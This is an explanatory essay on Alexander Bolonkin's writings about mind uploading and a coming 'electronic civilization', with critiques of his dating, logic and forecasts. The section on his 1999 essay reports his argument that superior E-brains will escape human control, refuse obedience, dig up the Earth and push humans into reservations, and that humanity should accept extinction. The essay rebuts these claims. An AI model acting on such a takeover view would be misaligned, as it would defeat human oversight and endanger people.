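# Alexander Bolonkin's early essays on human immortality and electronic civilization

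## Who Bolonkin was and how the essays appeared

Alexander Bolonkin (1933–2020) was a Soviet aerospace engineer and political prisoner who emigrated to the United States. From the early 1990s, he argued that electronic minds would soon displace biological humanity, and that people could survive the change by transferring the contents of their brains to computer chips. He made this case in Russian newspapers, the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, a self-published book, and a technical collection about levitation engines and space towers, which ends with four of his essays on the subject.

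### An engineer of control systems

Bolonkin came from Perm, in the Urals. He trained in aviation engineering and mathematics, and worked on aircraft at the Antonov design bureau and on rocket engines at the Glushko bureau. In 1971 he took the Soviet higher doctorate, a degree above the PhD, in mathematics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Within cybernetics he specialized in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system such as an aircraft along the best available path. Most of the papers from the 1960s and early 1970s that he lists at the end of his technical collection are on this subject. A blog reposted the collection's full text as Bolonkin's *The World of Tomorrow* (2018). In 1999 he introduced himself to journal readers as a specialist in computer sciences and mathematics, which was a fair description but did not include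 expertise on the brain.

In 1972 the KGB arrested Bolonkin for distributing works by the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. He spent most of the next fifteen years in labour camps and internal exile, where he continued inventing. The collection lists Russian patent applications from 1982 and 1983 for a radioisotope electric generator and for radioisotope propulsion. These are similar to the power sources he later gave his electronic people, whose brains run on radioisotope batteries and whose limbs run on small nuclear engines. His time in the camps may explain why the first customer for immortality in the 1999 essay is a dying dictator.

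Bolonkin left the Soviet Union in 1987, according to *Professor Alexander Bolonkin*, a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit on whose advisory board he sat. His author's note in *Femtotechnologies and Revolutionary Projects* (2011) gives 1988 as the year he arrived in the United States. There he did research for NASA and in US Air Force laboratories, and taught at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. His technical reports from those years cover wing shape, vibration damping, and search-and-attack problems. The immortality essays look like a sideline, written by someone with much more practice at estimating whether a machine could be built than at asking what a mind is.

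### Mind uploading before Bolonkin

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The wider hope behind it, called cybernetic immortality, is that a person could survive as information stored outside the biological body, but nobody has achieved either.

Both ideas depend on a claim about what a person is. A person might be moved into a computer file if they are a pattern that the body carries, but not if they are that particular body. The Russian philosopher David Dubrovsky, in *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality"), bases the pattern view on two principles. The first, which he credits to Alan Turing, is that physically different systems can perform the same set of functions. The second is that different carriers can hold the same information, as ink and sound can carry the same sentence. He concludes that a non-biological system could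 in principle reproduce the functions of a brain, including mental ones. This leaves open how to read the pattern out of a living brain, and whether a copy made while the original is still alive would be the same person or a second one.

Other writers had explored many of these ideas before Bolonkin published. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain layer by layer, removing each layer once the simulation matches it, until the mind runs entirely on a machine. He also described a gentler method, in which a portable computer observes its owner for years, learns to imitate them, and takes their place in a mechanical body when they die.

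The cyberneticists reached a similar view through ideas about evolution. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist in New York who was also a former Soviet dissident, met the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn in 1987. Joslyn began posting their "Cybernetic Manifesto" to an electronic mailing list in the autumn of 1989, according to a project history on the Principia Cybernetica Web, the site of the philosophical project the two founded. *Kybernetes* printed it in two parts, *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)* (1990) and *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part II)* (1990), under the heading "Communications".

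The central concept of the manifesto, whose Russian version is Turchin and Joslyn's *Кибернетический манифест*, is the "metasystem transition", in which several systems join into one whole and a new level of control appears above them. Turchin and Joslyn count the first self-copying molecules, multicellular organisms, the human mind and human society as large transitions of this kind. In their argument for immortality, death is useful to biological evolution because testing new genes requires replacing old bodies. Once culture becomes the leading branch of evolution, they argue, new variations come from human brains, so death destroys their source. Our bodies already replace their material continually while keeping their organization, and Turchin and Joslyn see no reason why this replacement could not extend to new materials and an unlimited lifespan.

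That last step is hasty. The body replaces old molecules with new ones of the same kind, which is weak evidence that it could replace them with silicon. Turchin and Joslyn themselves call their picture of the future abstract and vague.

They also predicted that some people would physically link their nervous systems into potentially immortal "superbeings". Joining would be voluntary, and most people would probably decline. Those who did would remain what they call "human plankton", unable to compete in space but living much as before. The politics of this alarmed some of its first readers. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica*, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen saw a dangerous, totalitarian ideology in the vocabulary of control, hierarchy and integration. Turchin and Joslyn replied that they meant the words technically and that human freedom was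 essential to their philosophy. Bolonkin's forecast is much harsher, because he expected the superior minds to push everyone else into reservations.

By August 1993 the project had a web page on the subject, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality*, which its editors revised in March 1997. They describe uploading as "the transfer of our mental organization to a very sophisticated computer system". They suggest a method without surgery, in which a computer would work so closely with its user that it came to anticipate the user's every reaction, and the computer part of this combined system would keep running after the user died. Together with Moravec's portable mimic, this is a clear forerunner of the method Bolonkin later presented as new, rebuilding a person from a lifelong recording. In 1994, the year Bolonkin gives for his own first articles, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders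 of artificial intelligence, made the general prediction to a wide audience. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely, and would then decide for themselves how long to live.

It is hard to establish how much of this Bolonkin had read. His first journal essay, *The twenty-first century* (1999), lists two works as references and further reading, Turchin's dialogue on metasystem transitions and an article by E. Moritz on transitions, memes and "cybernetics immortality", both from a 1995 volume of the journal *World Futures*. So he knew Turchin's line of thought by the late 1990s. The essay does not list Moravec. When Bolonkin reprinted it in his collection, he dropped Turchin and Moritz too, and cited only his own writings and press coverage of them. Someone who reads only the collection could easily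 think he invented the whole programme.

### Publication history

Most of the dates below are Bolonkin's own, from the essays and reference lists in the collection.

- **1993:** the electronic book *Human Immortality and Electronic Civilization*, in English and Russian.
- **1994:** his first articles on the subject.
- **September 1995:** "Stop the Earth. I step off", in a newspaper in Minsk.
- **11 October 1995:** "If Not We, Then Our Children Will Be The Last Generation Of Human Beings", in the Russian weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*.
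- **22 November 1995:** a reply by the editor Oleg Moroz, "Isn't It High Time To Smash Computers With a Hammer?", on the ethics of destroying electronic minds to save humanity.
- **6 March 1996:** "End of Humanity, but not End of World", in *Novoe Russkoe Slovo*, a Russian-language newspaper in New York.
- **8 September 1998:** an interview in the Moscow newspaper *Izvestia* under the headline "Man Is Immortal!". Dubrovsky, who supports the goal but disputes Bolonkin's route to it, recalls that he promised immortality by 2020. Bolonkin died in December of that year, aged 87.
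- **1999:** the essay on electronic civilization, in *Kybernetes* 28(3), pages 325–334.
- **2004:** "Twenty-first century – the beginning of human immortality", in *Kybernetes* 33(9/10), pages 1535–1542.
- **20 December 2006:** a US patent application for a "Method of Recording and Saving of Human Soul".
- **2007:** the third edition of *Human Immortality and Electronic Civilization*, 66 pages in English and Russian, from the self-publishing company Lulu.
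- **2006 or 2007:** *New Concepts, Ideas and Innovations in Aerospace, Technology and Human Sciences*, from the publisher Nova. Part C reprints both *Kybernetes* essays and adds "Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence" and "Breakthrough to Immortality".

He returned to the theme in a book for Elsevier in 2011.

### Why the dates need care

These pieces did not appear in the order Bolonkin wrote them. He revised old texts, often by adding a sentence without changing those around it, so "now" can refer to several different times in a single essay.

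The 1999 essay, for example, carries the note "Revised August 1997", yet in it Bolonkin mentions a supercomputer that IBM designed in October 1998. The reprint in the collection was published later but has an older text with newer captions. It lacks the sentence about the supercomputer, and in the body Bolonkin gives a price as current in "December, 1996" and describes a graph of computer power with real data up to 1996. In the caption under that graph, the real data run to 2005.

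This matters because Bolonkin often forecasts by counting from the present. Both versions place the danger to humanity "approximately 20-30 years from now". That means 2015 to 2025 if counted from 1995, when he was already making the argument in newspapers, but 2027 to 2037 for someone reading the collection in 2007.

The essay that *Kybernetes* published in 2004 was written several years earlier. Bolonkin's general list of publications includes it under both 1995 and 2004. He discusses Moroz's reply of November 1995 and says that the best supercomputers will need another three to five years to match the brain, then adds in brackets that Intel built a machine of the required power in December 1996. The main text therefore probably dates from 1996, with the bracket added afterwards. At least one passage in the reprint seems to be later. There he expects the first transfers in 10 to 20 years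 and affordable ones after "another 10-20 years", which he equates with 2030 to 2045. These dates only fit if he was counting from between 2005 and 2010.

The dates given for the other two essays are wrong in the opposite direction. Bolonkin dates both to 1999. But in "Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence" he mentions Iraqi fighters shooting down an American Predator drone, which happened in December 2002, and says the United States stopped flying to the Moon thirty years ago, which also points to about 2002. "Breakthrough to Immortality" is a translation of a Russian article that he dates to 1999, yet it cites a novel published in 2003 and shows a robot exhibited at Expo 2005. He may well have drafted both essays in 1999, but the printed versions date from several years later.

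The book dates are also uncertain. Bolonkin dates the electronic book to 1993 in the individual essays but to 1999 in the general list. He also says the 1993 book includes some of his Russian articles, although he dates the first articles to 1994. Perhaps he started the book in 1993. Some lists date the collection to 2006, but a note in its opening chapter says the chapter was published earlier, on 28 February 2007, so the collection cannot have gone to press before then. Bolonkin dates it to 2007 in his 2011 author's note.

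The 1999 essay appeared in *Kybernetes* without the checking by other specialists that journal publication usually suggests. The journal ran it as a "communication", as it had the Cybernetic Manifesto nine years earlier, and the editor added a note that communications "are not sent to referees", so that readers could have them sooner. Newspapers and Lulu do not use referees, and it is unclear whether any read the 2004 essay.

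## The 1999 essay on electronic civilization

In *The twenty-first century*, a 1999 essay in *Kybernetes*, Bolonkin starts from a law that he believes governs all of nature. He argues that computers are the next stage of evolution, that they will not stay under human control, and that nobody can prevent this. Most of these claims rest on the law. He ends by advising humanity to accept its own extinction.

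### The law of increasing complexity

Bolonkin divides the world into biological and technical systems, which differ mainly in that biological ones can reproduce without limit. A system that can do this fills all the space open to it and lasts as long as the conditions that produced it do not change much. Once it is plentiful, a more complex system can use it as a base, reproduce in turn, and become the base for something more complex still. Each new level gains complexity by simplifying or destroying the levels below it. Bolonkin calls this the law of increasing complexity. He also calls it "the very purpose for the existence of Nature", a much bigger claim that he relies on at the end of the essay.

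Bolonkin cites the history of life as evidence. Self-copying molecules came first, then micro-organisms, plants, plant-eating animals, predators, and finally humans, who use everything beneath them, including lifeless matter.

This is a single history, and Bolonkin does not look for counterexamples, of which there are many. Parasites often lose organs that their ancestors had, and bacteria have stayed bacteria for billions of years while vastly outnumbering animals. The most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but that could happen without any law. Life started out about as simple as it could be, so random change could go far only toward greater complexity.

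The destructive half of the law is weaker. Bolonkin says that when one system becomes more complex, others become less so, and that this keeps his law consistent with the law of entropy, the physical principle that disorder in an isolated system does not fall. But thermodynamics does not require this trade-off. A plant builds itself with energy from sunlight and gives off heat, and no other organism has to become simpler as a result. Every level in Bolonkin's sequence also still exists; grass, for example, survived the arrival of predators. If the history of life shows a law, it is that the lower levels mostly survive.

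### Computers as the next level

Bolonkin thinks humanity has already produced the next level without noticing. IBM's SSEC calculator of 1948 had 23,000 relays and 13,000 vacuum tubes, and performed one multiplication a second. The Cray J90 of the 1990s could perform 3.2 billion operations a second. He expected computers to match the human brain by the end of the twentieth century, after less than two hundred years of development, whereas biological evolution took tens of millions of years.

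He considers a computer to match the brain when it has the same processing power, which he puts at one teraflop, or a trillion operations a second. He calls such a machine a human-equivalent computer (HEC). In a figure caption he equates one teraflop with 10¹⁴ bits a second, but he does not derive either number from anything known about brains. He uses the term "E-brain" for an electronic brain that equals or exceeds the human one, together with the robots that carry out its commands.

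Bolonkin moves too easily from computing speed to having a mind, which are very different things. By his measure, a human-equivalent computer existed before the essay came out, because Intel had built a teraflop supercomputer in December 1996. But nobody thought that machine had a mind. It was an extremely fast calculator, and Bolonkin notes in the collection that Intel planned to use it to calculate nuclear explosions.

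Bolonkin predicts that the E-brain will surpass the human level and improve itself millions of times faster than natural selection improved the brain, partly because it will not have to study. It will learn a language or a science in the time it takes to write the data into memory, at first minutes and later seconds. He was right about copying, since people can duplicate a trained program in minutes but cannot duplicate a trained surgeon. However, copying only spreads existing knowledge, and Bolonkin does not explain how the E-brain would make discoveries or redesign itself.

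Computers also do not reproduce, which his law requires. Later in the essay, he argues that a lone E-brain would have to build others because it would eventually succumb to a fault or a natural disaster, and could not do research as quickly as a group. He adds that it would build only its equals, because it cannot make anything above its own level. This is hard to reconcile with an E-brain that keeps improving itself.

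### The ape analogy

Bolonkin imagines a reader who welcomes all this because robots will be excellent servants, with no human desires, requests for raises or wars. He replies that the E-brain will soon be hundreds or thousands of times more capable than people. This misses the reader's point, which was about what robots would want rather than how clever they would be.

Bolonkin argues, by analogy with apes, that a higher mind has never served a lower one and never will. Humans do not work for apes, but experiment on them and kill them when they are in the way. He expects E-brains to treat humans the same way. In his view, the best people can hope for is a reservation, where E-creatures will look at them as visitors look at animals in a zoo. He says humans could not even become pets, because E-creatures will live in places without air or water. He also argues that E-creatures will not help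 people catch up, just as humans do not try to raise the intelligence of dogs. He says a government would forbid that, since clever dogs would immediately ask for equal rights.

The comparison is flawed because apes did not design humans. Evolution gave people their appetites for food, territory and status, whereas engineers have at least some influence over what their machines pursue, though that influence may prove unreliable. Higher minds can also serve lower ones. Parents of a newborn do little else for months because of what they care about, and their greater intelligence does not prevent it. Bolonkin's other main example, the European conquest of the Americas, does not involve a higher mind, since he himself attributes the conquest to ships, guns and cannons.

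Bolonkin makes a better argument almost in passing. He says the E-society will need minerals to build more E-creatures and will dig up the whole surface of the Earth to get them. People would die because they live where the minerals are. For this to happen, the machines need only have a goal that uses a lot of material and no competing goal of keeping people alive; they don't have to despise anyone. Later writers on the risks of AI have relied heavily on this kind of reasoning. But Bolonkin still has to show that E-brains would want to multiply without limit, and for that he goes back to the law of increasing complexity.

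### Control, races and the dying dictator

Bolonkin expects his critics to propose destroying all computers, strictly controlling their development, or building only machines that must save mankind before thinking about themselves, a rule he attributes to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He replies to all three that a state that holds back technology falls behind, and more advanced states then conquer it, as Europeans conquered the Americas.

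This is a fair reply to a ban by one country, but it is much weaker against a ban that the leading countries adopt and enforce together. It hardly counts against building obedient machines, because a country could do that and stay ahead, unless obedience made the machines much less useful. Bolonkin's only argument that machines could not be kept obedient is his comparison with apes again. He says apes could not keep a man under control because the man would outwit them.

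His two claims are also in tension. If the E-brain enslaves whoever builds it, nobody gains by building it first, and a ruler who believed Bolonkin would have good reason to sign a ban. Bolonkin raises this objection himself, and it explains why his argument needs a dictator who is old and dying.

The dictator in Bolonkin's story has little to lose. The E-brain offers to record the contents of his brain, which Bolonkin believes make up the whole personality. The dictator would then become an E-man, Bolonkin's word for a person who exists on chips in an artificial body. He can move to a newer chip when one wears out, and a duplicate in a storehouse protects him even against total destruction. He will spend his state's resources to get this, and he can recruit the best scientists in the world by promising them the same immortality when they begin to die. Democracies that have outlawed the work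 will then be at his mercy.

Bolonkin's portrait of a tyrant is believable, and he had unusual experience of tyranny for an engineer. But the E-brain makes the offer, so somebody must already have built it, presumably for other reasons. If human scientists make the offer instead, they are promising something they do not yet know how to do. The dictator also has to trust the E-brain, which, according to Bolonkin, has no reason to keep its word to a lower mind.

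The race is real in 2026, but some people in it want to slow it down by agreement. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Bolonkin never considers this kind of partial, shared restraint.

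### The Supreme Mind and leaving "with dignity"

Bolonkin predicts that the E-society will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy. It can send receivers ahead and transmit minds to them, so it will not need large spaceships, and he thinks it could settle the nearest stars within a thousand years. Different E-civilizations may fight wars. Higher levels will grow on top of them, and if the universe is finite, the process may end in a single Super Brain that controls the laws of nature. Bolonkin calls this the Supreme Mind and says it will be God. He expects it to survive the collapse of the universe in some ten billion years and to start the next universe off with electronic life. Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a collapse now looks unlikely.

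Bolonkin predicts that a small number of humans will remain in zoos and reservations. In the 1999 version, he adds that a few hundred or a few thousand leaders, top scientists and very rich people will live on as E-creatures. But in the next sentence he says that a chip and body will cost $1,000 to $5,000 in 2020–2030, which most people in industrial countries could afford. Perhaps he meant that the elite would go first. In the collection, he removed the sentence about the elite and dated the zoos to the twenty-second century, which makes the forecast more consistent and less frightening.

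However, moving to a chip would not exempt anyone from Bolonkin's law. E-men would be one more level, and the levels above would use them up or displace them in turn. Bolonkin does not ask how long an immortal could expect to last under this law.

Bolonkin concludes that humanity has completed its historical mission. He writes that people "must leave with dignity", without clinging to their existence or obstructing the electronic society. He offers the consolation that humans may be the first in the galaxy to create such a society, since otherwise E-creatures from elsewhere would already have arrived.

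Bolonkin's advice would not follow even if his earlier claims were true. The fact that nature tends towards something is not a reason to help it along. Ageing and death are natural tendencies too, and Bolonkin spent decades looking for a way to defeat them. He tries to justify this advice by calling his law the purpose of nature, so that resistance becomes "an action against Nature", but this assumes what he needs to prove. He also says that attempts to resist will always fail. If so, human obstruction could not threaten the E-brains, and it is unclear why he asks people to refrain from it.

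Other writers of the time also presented the transition to a machine world as both certain and morally good. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) finds this pattern in Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others. He traces it to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief, in which God has already decided to end a corrupt world and give the saved new, glorified bodies. Kurzweil also has a law, the "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems must grow exponentially. Bolonkin fits the pattern well, except that his God arrives at the end of the process and that in 1999 he is much less sure than Moravec or Kurzweil that ordinary people will be among the saved. Resembling a religious prophecy does not make a forecast wrong, and Geraci's case does not depend on whether these forecasts are correct. But the resemblance may help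 explain why Bolonkin felt so little need to argue for the "must".

### The forecasts

Bolonkin attached dates and prices to his predictions, in texts that he revised at different times.

| Event | Date | Price | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to all humanity | 20–30 years from writing | | 1999 essay |
| Computers match the human brain | End of the 20th century | | 1999 essay |
| Computers match the human brain | About 2010 | | Figure caption in the collection |
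| Teraflop machine (already built) | December 1996 | $55 million | 1999 essay, collection version |
| Teraflop machine | 2005 | $1 million | 1999 essay, collection version |
| Teraflop chip | 2015 | $1,000 | 1999 essay, collection version |
| Immortality | By 2020 | | *Izvestia* interview (1998), as Dubrovsky recalls it |
| Chip and body, for most people in industrial countries | 2020–2030 | $1,000–5,000 ($2,000–5,000 in the collection) | 1999 essay |
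| First transfers, for the very rich | 10–20 years from writing | Several million dollars | 2004 essay, collection version |
| Chip and body, for most people in developed countries | 2030–2045 | A few thousand dollars | 2004 essay, collection version |
| Immortality for practically everyone on Earth | 10–15 years after that | | 2004 essay, collection version |
| HEC cheap enough for most people in industrial countries | After 2040 | | Figure caption in the collection |

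Bolonkin moved his predicted date for immortality later as he revised. In *Izvestia* in 1998, he gave 2020. In the collection, about nine years later, he gave 2030–2045 in one place and after 2040 in another. The *Izvestia* date may refer to the first success and the later ones to an affordable product, but he also moved the date for an affordable product later.

Bolonkin's price forecast does not follow from the growth rates he gives. A fall from $55 million to $1,000 is a factor of 55,000, or about 15.7 halvings. He says that the speed and memory of computers double every three to five years. If prices halved at the same pace, the fall would take 47 to 79 years and end between about 2044 and 2075, but he allows 19 years. He also says that computers halve in size every three to five years, so the power in a given volume would quadruple over that period. Even if prices fell at that faster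 rate, the fall would take 24 to 39 years.

He also says that speed and memory grew a millionfold in fifty years. That is about 20 doublings, or one every 2.5 years. This is faster than the rate he states but still too slow for his forecast, since at that pace the $1,000 teraflop would arrive around 2036.

To get there by 2015, the price had to halve about every 14 or 15 months. The machines he mentions improved at about that rate. Their speed rose from one multiplication a second in 1948 to a trillion operations a second at the end of 1996, which is about 40 doublings in 49 years, or one every 15 months. This trend measures the speed of the best machines, not their price, but it suggests that he extended a curve on a graph and never compared it with the rule of thumb in his own text.

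### What had happened by 2026

The price of a teraflop fell even faster than Bolonkin predicted, reaching a fifth of his forecast seven years early. On 25 June 2008 the chip maker AMD (2008) announced the first teraflop graphics card, the ATI Radeon HD 4850. Its suggested price was $199, according to both *ATI Radeon HD 4850 and 4870 officially released* (De Maesschalck, 2008) and *The Radeon HD 4850 & 4870* (Shimpi and Wilson, 2008).

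The comparison slightly favors AMD's card, because Intel's supercomputer reached its teraflop on a standard test using 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's figure was a theoretical peak in less precise 32-bit arithmetic, and at 64 bits the card could do about a fifth as much. Five cards would have cost $995, not including a computer. But by the end of 2013 the Sony PlayStation 4, a complete machine, offered 1.84 teraflops at 32 bits for $399. Bolonkin's forecast of hardware prices was good and somewhat cautious.

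Capable machines came later, and their developers used far more than a teraflop to train and run them. The independent evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), reports that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers evaluators can check. There is also some evidence for the self-improvement Bolonkin expected. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

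Nobody had moved a human mind to a computer by 2020, and there is still no way to do it. Dubrovsky, who called Bolonkin's date too optimistic, mentions an announcement by IBM that it would build a supercomputer equal to the brain by 2019. People had teraflop machines at home well before then, so IBM must have put the brain's power far higher than Bolonkin did. Dubrovsky doubts that more power would be enough. He points out that nobody knows how to copy all the information out of a brain, or even what that information would include. His main objection is that even a complete copy would be only a record, without the consciousness needed for it to be a person. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 4090, with a peak of 82.6 teraflops for $1,599. By Bolonkin's measure, that is the power of about eighty human brains, at a price he thought would buy one chip and a body.

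## The essays on immortality and the soul

In 1999 Bolonkin wrote about electronic minds mainly as a danger to humanity, but the next two essays in the collection are about what such minds could do for individuals. In "Twenty-First Century – The Beginning of Human Immortality", which *Kybernetes* published in 2004, he explains why people should want to leave their bodies and how the living would get along with those who had. In "Science, Soul, Paradise, and Artificial Intelligence", he answers readers who had said that an artificial person could never have a soul.

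### Cells and chips

Bolonkin estimates that humanity spends 15–25% of its labour and resources on health. He credits medicine with antibiotics, transplants and a doubling of the average lifespan in two hundred years, but believes it cannot make people immortal. He thinks it can add another 5 to 10 years at most, raising the average from 70 to 80. In his view, these would be poor years, in which pensioners would need care that the young had to pay for.

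Bolonkin argues that no medicine could keep a body going forever, because the atoms in a living molecule constantly jostle one another. Even in ideal conditions, the pushes from an atom's neighbours would eventually add up by chance and knock it out of its place in the chain. The cell then stops working properly and may turn cancerous.

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Life expectancy worldwide rose from about 65 years in 1995 to about 73 in 2024, although Japan's has reached about 84, above his figure of 80. The argument behind the forecast is weaker. Cells constantly repair their DNA, and the body replaces many of the cells that die. People age because this repair falls short, but the jostling of atoms doesn't make that inevitable, since the line of cells that leads to each new egg and sperm has kept going for billions of years.

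Bolonkin says that chips can last for thousands of years, but atoms jostle in chips too, and engineers expect a working processor to last far less time. He also says that chips can be made of helium, a gas, though he or his translator probably meant germanium. His better point, from 1999, is that a mind could move to a new chip before the old one wore out. Immortality would then depend on copying the mind rather than on the durability of silicon.

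### Moroz's hammer

In his 1995 reply to Bolonkin, the editor Oleg Moroz asked whether it was time to smash computers with a hammer. Bolonkin responds by asking who would be inside them. He says that once the price falls, the very old and the incurably ill will be the first to transfer into computers. Anyone who smashed the computers, he argues, would be killing their own parents and giving up their own chance of immortality.

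This answer is clever, but it only works after the parents have transferred. Moroz was worried about the machines themselves. In the 1999 essay, the E-brain exists before anyone has transferred, since it makes the offer to the dying dictator, and destroying it then would not kill anyone's parents.

Bolonkin also uses the parents to present a gentler future than he did in 1999. The first E-men will still love their children, so he thinks they probably won't destroy humanity and will live alongside humans for a while. He predicts that the birth rate will fall, or someone will curb it, and old people will keep becoming E-men until there are only enough humans left for zoos and small reservations. As the gap in intelligence grows, the E-men's feelings for humans will fade to what we feel for apes "or even bugs". In the second essay he compares humans to ants and says he doesn't know anyone who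 does charity work for ants.

This undermines his answer to Moroz, that smashing the computers is murder because they contain our parents, who still love us. Bolonkin counts feelings as part of the soul, so if that love disappears, part of the parent disappears too. When an American television host asked him whether an electronic person would be identical to the original, emotions included, he answered, "At first - yes!" The answer leaves open how long the emotions would stay the same, which matters to his argument against smashing the computers.

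### The story of Sid

Bolonkin then looks for signs that the work has begun. He describes the small mobile robots that Kevin Warwick built at the University of Reading, and Cog, a robot from Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. The group hoped Cog would model the abilities of a six-month-old baby within ten years. Bolonkin reports that Brooks would consider his work complete once he had created the world's smartest cat. Both projects were real, but neither involved copying a person's brain.

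Bolonkin's one example of copying is a boy called Sid. He found the story, by Igor Tsaryov, in the newspaper *The Russian Advertisement*, which had reprinted it from another paper, *It's Hard to Believe*. According to Tsaryov, the US defense department was running a secret project named "Computer Maugli", after the boy raised by wolves in *The Jungle Book*. A 33-year-old woman, Nadine M., had given birth to a son who could not survive. While he was on life support for a few days, researchers scanned his brain and copied the electrical potentials of its neurons into model neurons in a computer. A participant named Roiler, whose first name Bolonkin gives as "Steem(?)", supposedly told a Las Vegas conference that they had captured 60% of the neurons.

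The copy begins to develop. The father tries to destroy it, but both parents later come to treat it as their child. They can see, hear and "hold" Sid through virtual reality. A young hacker then steals some of the files and produces a defective twin. By the end of the story, the parents are demanding better protection against computer viruses.

Bolonkin reports all this as fact and attributes the lack of evidence to secrecy. He regrets that the Americans are keeping the important details secret, including how they copied the neurons, and predicts that other countries will repeat the result, as they did with the atomic bomb.

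Tsaryov's account is the only known source for the project, the child and Roiler's talk. He may have been the journalist and poet Igor Tsaryov (1955–2013), whose real surname was Mogila and who became an editor at *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Kradozhen-Mazurova (2018), in *Река Поэзии Капитана Игоря Царёва* ("The River of Poetry of Captain Igor Tsaryov"), describes his bestselling 1998 *Encyclopedia of Miracles*, which offered materialist explanations for supposedly supernatural events. The name and the interest in marvels fit, but she does not connect him with Sid.

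Bolonkin's own essay contains a good reason to reject the story. Just before telling it, he says that the most powerful supercomputer can model 40–60 million neurons and that a brain has ten billion. Sixty percent of ten billion is six billion, 100 to 150 times what that computer could model. (The usual modern estimate is about 86 billion neurons, which makes the gap much wider.) Recording the potential of each neuron in a living infant would have been harder still. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, and even a perfect record of the potentials would not show how the neurons are connected.

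Researchers had achieved much less by 2026. In March of that year, ForkLog's *Researchers Upload Simulated Fly Brain into a 'Matrix'* (2026) reported that the company Eon Systems had simulated 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly, with 50 million connections, and placed the model in a virtual environment. Sid's scanners would have needed about 48,000 times as many neurons. A brain scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, fully expects mind uploading to happen one day but says "we're nowhere close".

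### The soul as information

The second essay begins with the objection that a person has a soul and a machine never will. Bolonkin replies that nobody who says this can explain what "soul" means, so he works out a meaning from what believers expect a soul to do. It must remember its past life, recognize its relatives in heaven and still care about them, because nobody would want a soul that remembered nothing. He concludes that a soul is a person without a body, by which he means the information in the brain: memories, knowledge, skills, habits, feelings and ways of behaving. He adds that this information isn't material, just as believers say the soul isn't. If people learn to move it, he argues, they can move the soul to an artificial body or a clone.

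Bolonkin has shown, at most, that a soul must include memories and attachments, not that it consists only of them. A diary contains memories and attachments too, but it doesn't experience anything, and a believer would say that the soul is what experiences. Dubrovsky makes a secular version of this objection when he argues that a complete copy would be only a record.

The Principia Cybernetica Web avoids some of this trouble by associating the soul with the highest level of control in the organization of a human being. Control is something a system does, so a file in storage would not yet be a soul. In Bolonkin's account, the soul can be stored on a disk or travel through space for millions of years as a beam of light before a receiver turns it back into a person. He adds that it might "resurrect" without a receiver, since high-energy radiation can produce particles of matter near a black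 hole. However, producing particles does not arrange them into a brain.

Bolonkin clearly distinguishes a person from their body when he discusses cloning. He calls cloning an illusion of immortality because a singer's clone would inherit the voice but none of the memories. He thinks a copy of a person's information would be that person, but some of his readers disagreed.

### Sleep and the second candidate

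Some readers objected that the old brain would still die after the transfer, and the inner self with it. Bolonkin answers that we "die" every night when we fall asleep and "resurrect" in the morning with a changed inner self, and that nobody minds. He concludes that recording the brain's information is just a move to another carrier.

But Bolonkin also says in the same passage that the brain keeps working at night, which is one important difference between sleep and death. Another is that only one person wakes up in the morning, whereas there may be two after a copy. Bolonkin acknowledges this in the first essay, where E-men reproduce by recording their minds onto new chips. Parent and offspring are identical only at the first moment, then drift apart and may even become enemies.

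This causes a logical problem. If a woman is the same person as each of her two copies, then the copies must be the same person as each other. But people who are plotting against each other are not one person. Bolonkin could reply that she was one person until the copying and then branched into several. But then the woman still lying in the hospital bed is one of the branches, and she will die there. His plan to evacuate a doomed planet by laser has the same problem, because the beam carries away information while the people who sent it stay on the planet.

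The complexity researcher Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that a replica of your brain could not preserve your self, even if the original brain had stopped. He imagines an exact but inactive replica. If someone switched it on while you were awake, it would have its own stream of experience, separate from yours. If your brain instead shut down completely and a surgeon replaced it with the replica and started it, Solé argues that the replica's self would wake up, not you. No measurement could distinguish the replica from your old brain, so he concludes that restarting the old brain would have had the same result. In his view, any complete stop ends the self, and the person who wakes up is someone else with your memories.

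He accepts that this applies to real patients. People have recovered from severe hypothermia after hours without detectable brain activity, and on his view none of them truly woke up.

The last step of Solé's argument is weak. He starts from the idea that two physically identical brains can have different selves, so the physical facts don't determine whose self it is. But he then uses the physical likeness of the two brains to decide whose self the old one would have. If identical brains can have different selves, the replica's waking up as somebody new doesn't show who would wake up in the original. His argument doesn't support Bolonkin's comparison with sleep either, because it is about a complete stop in brain activity. Solé leaves partial losses of activity as an open question.

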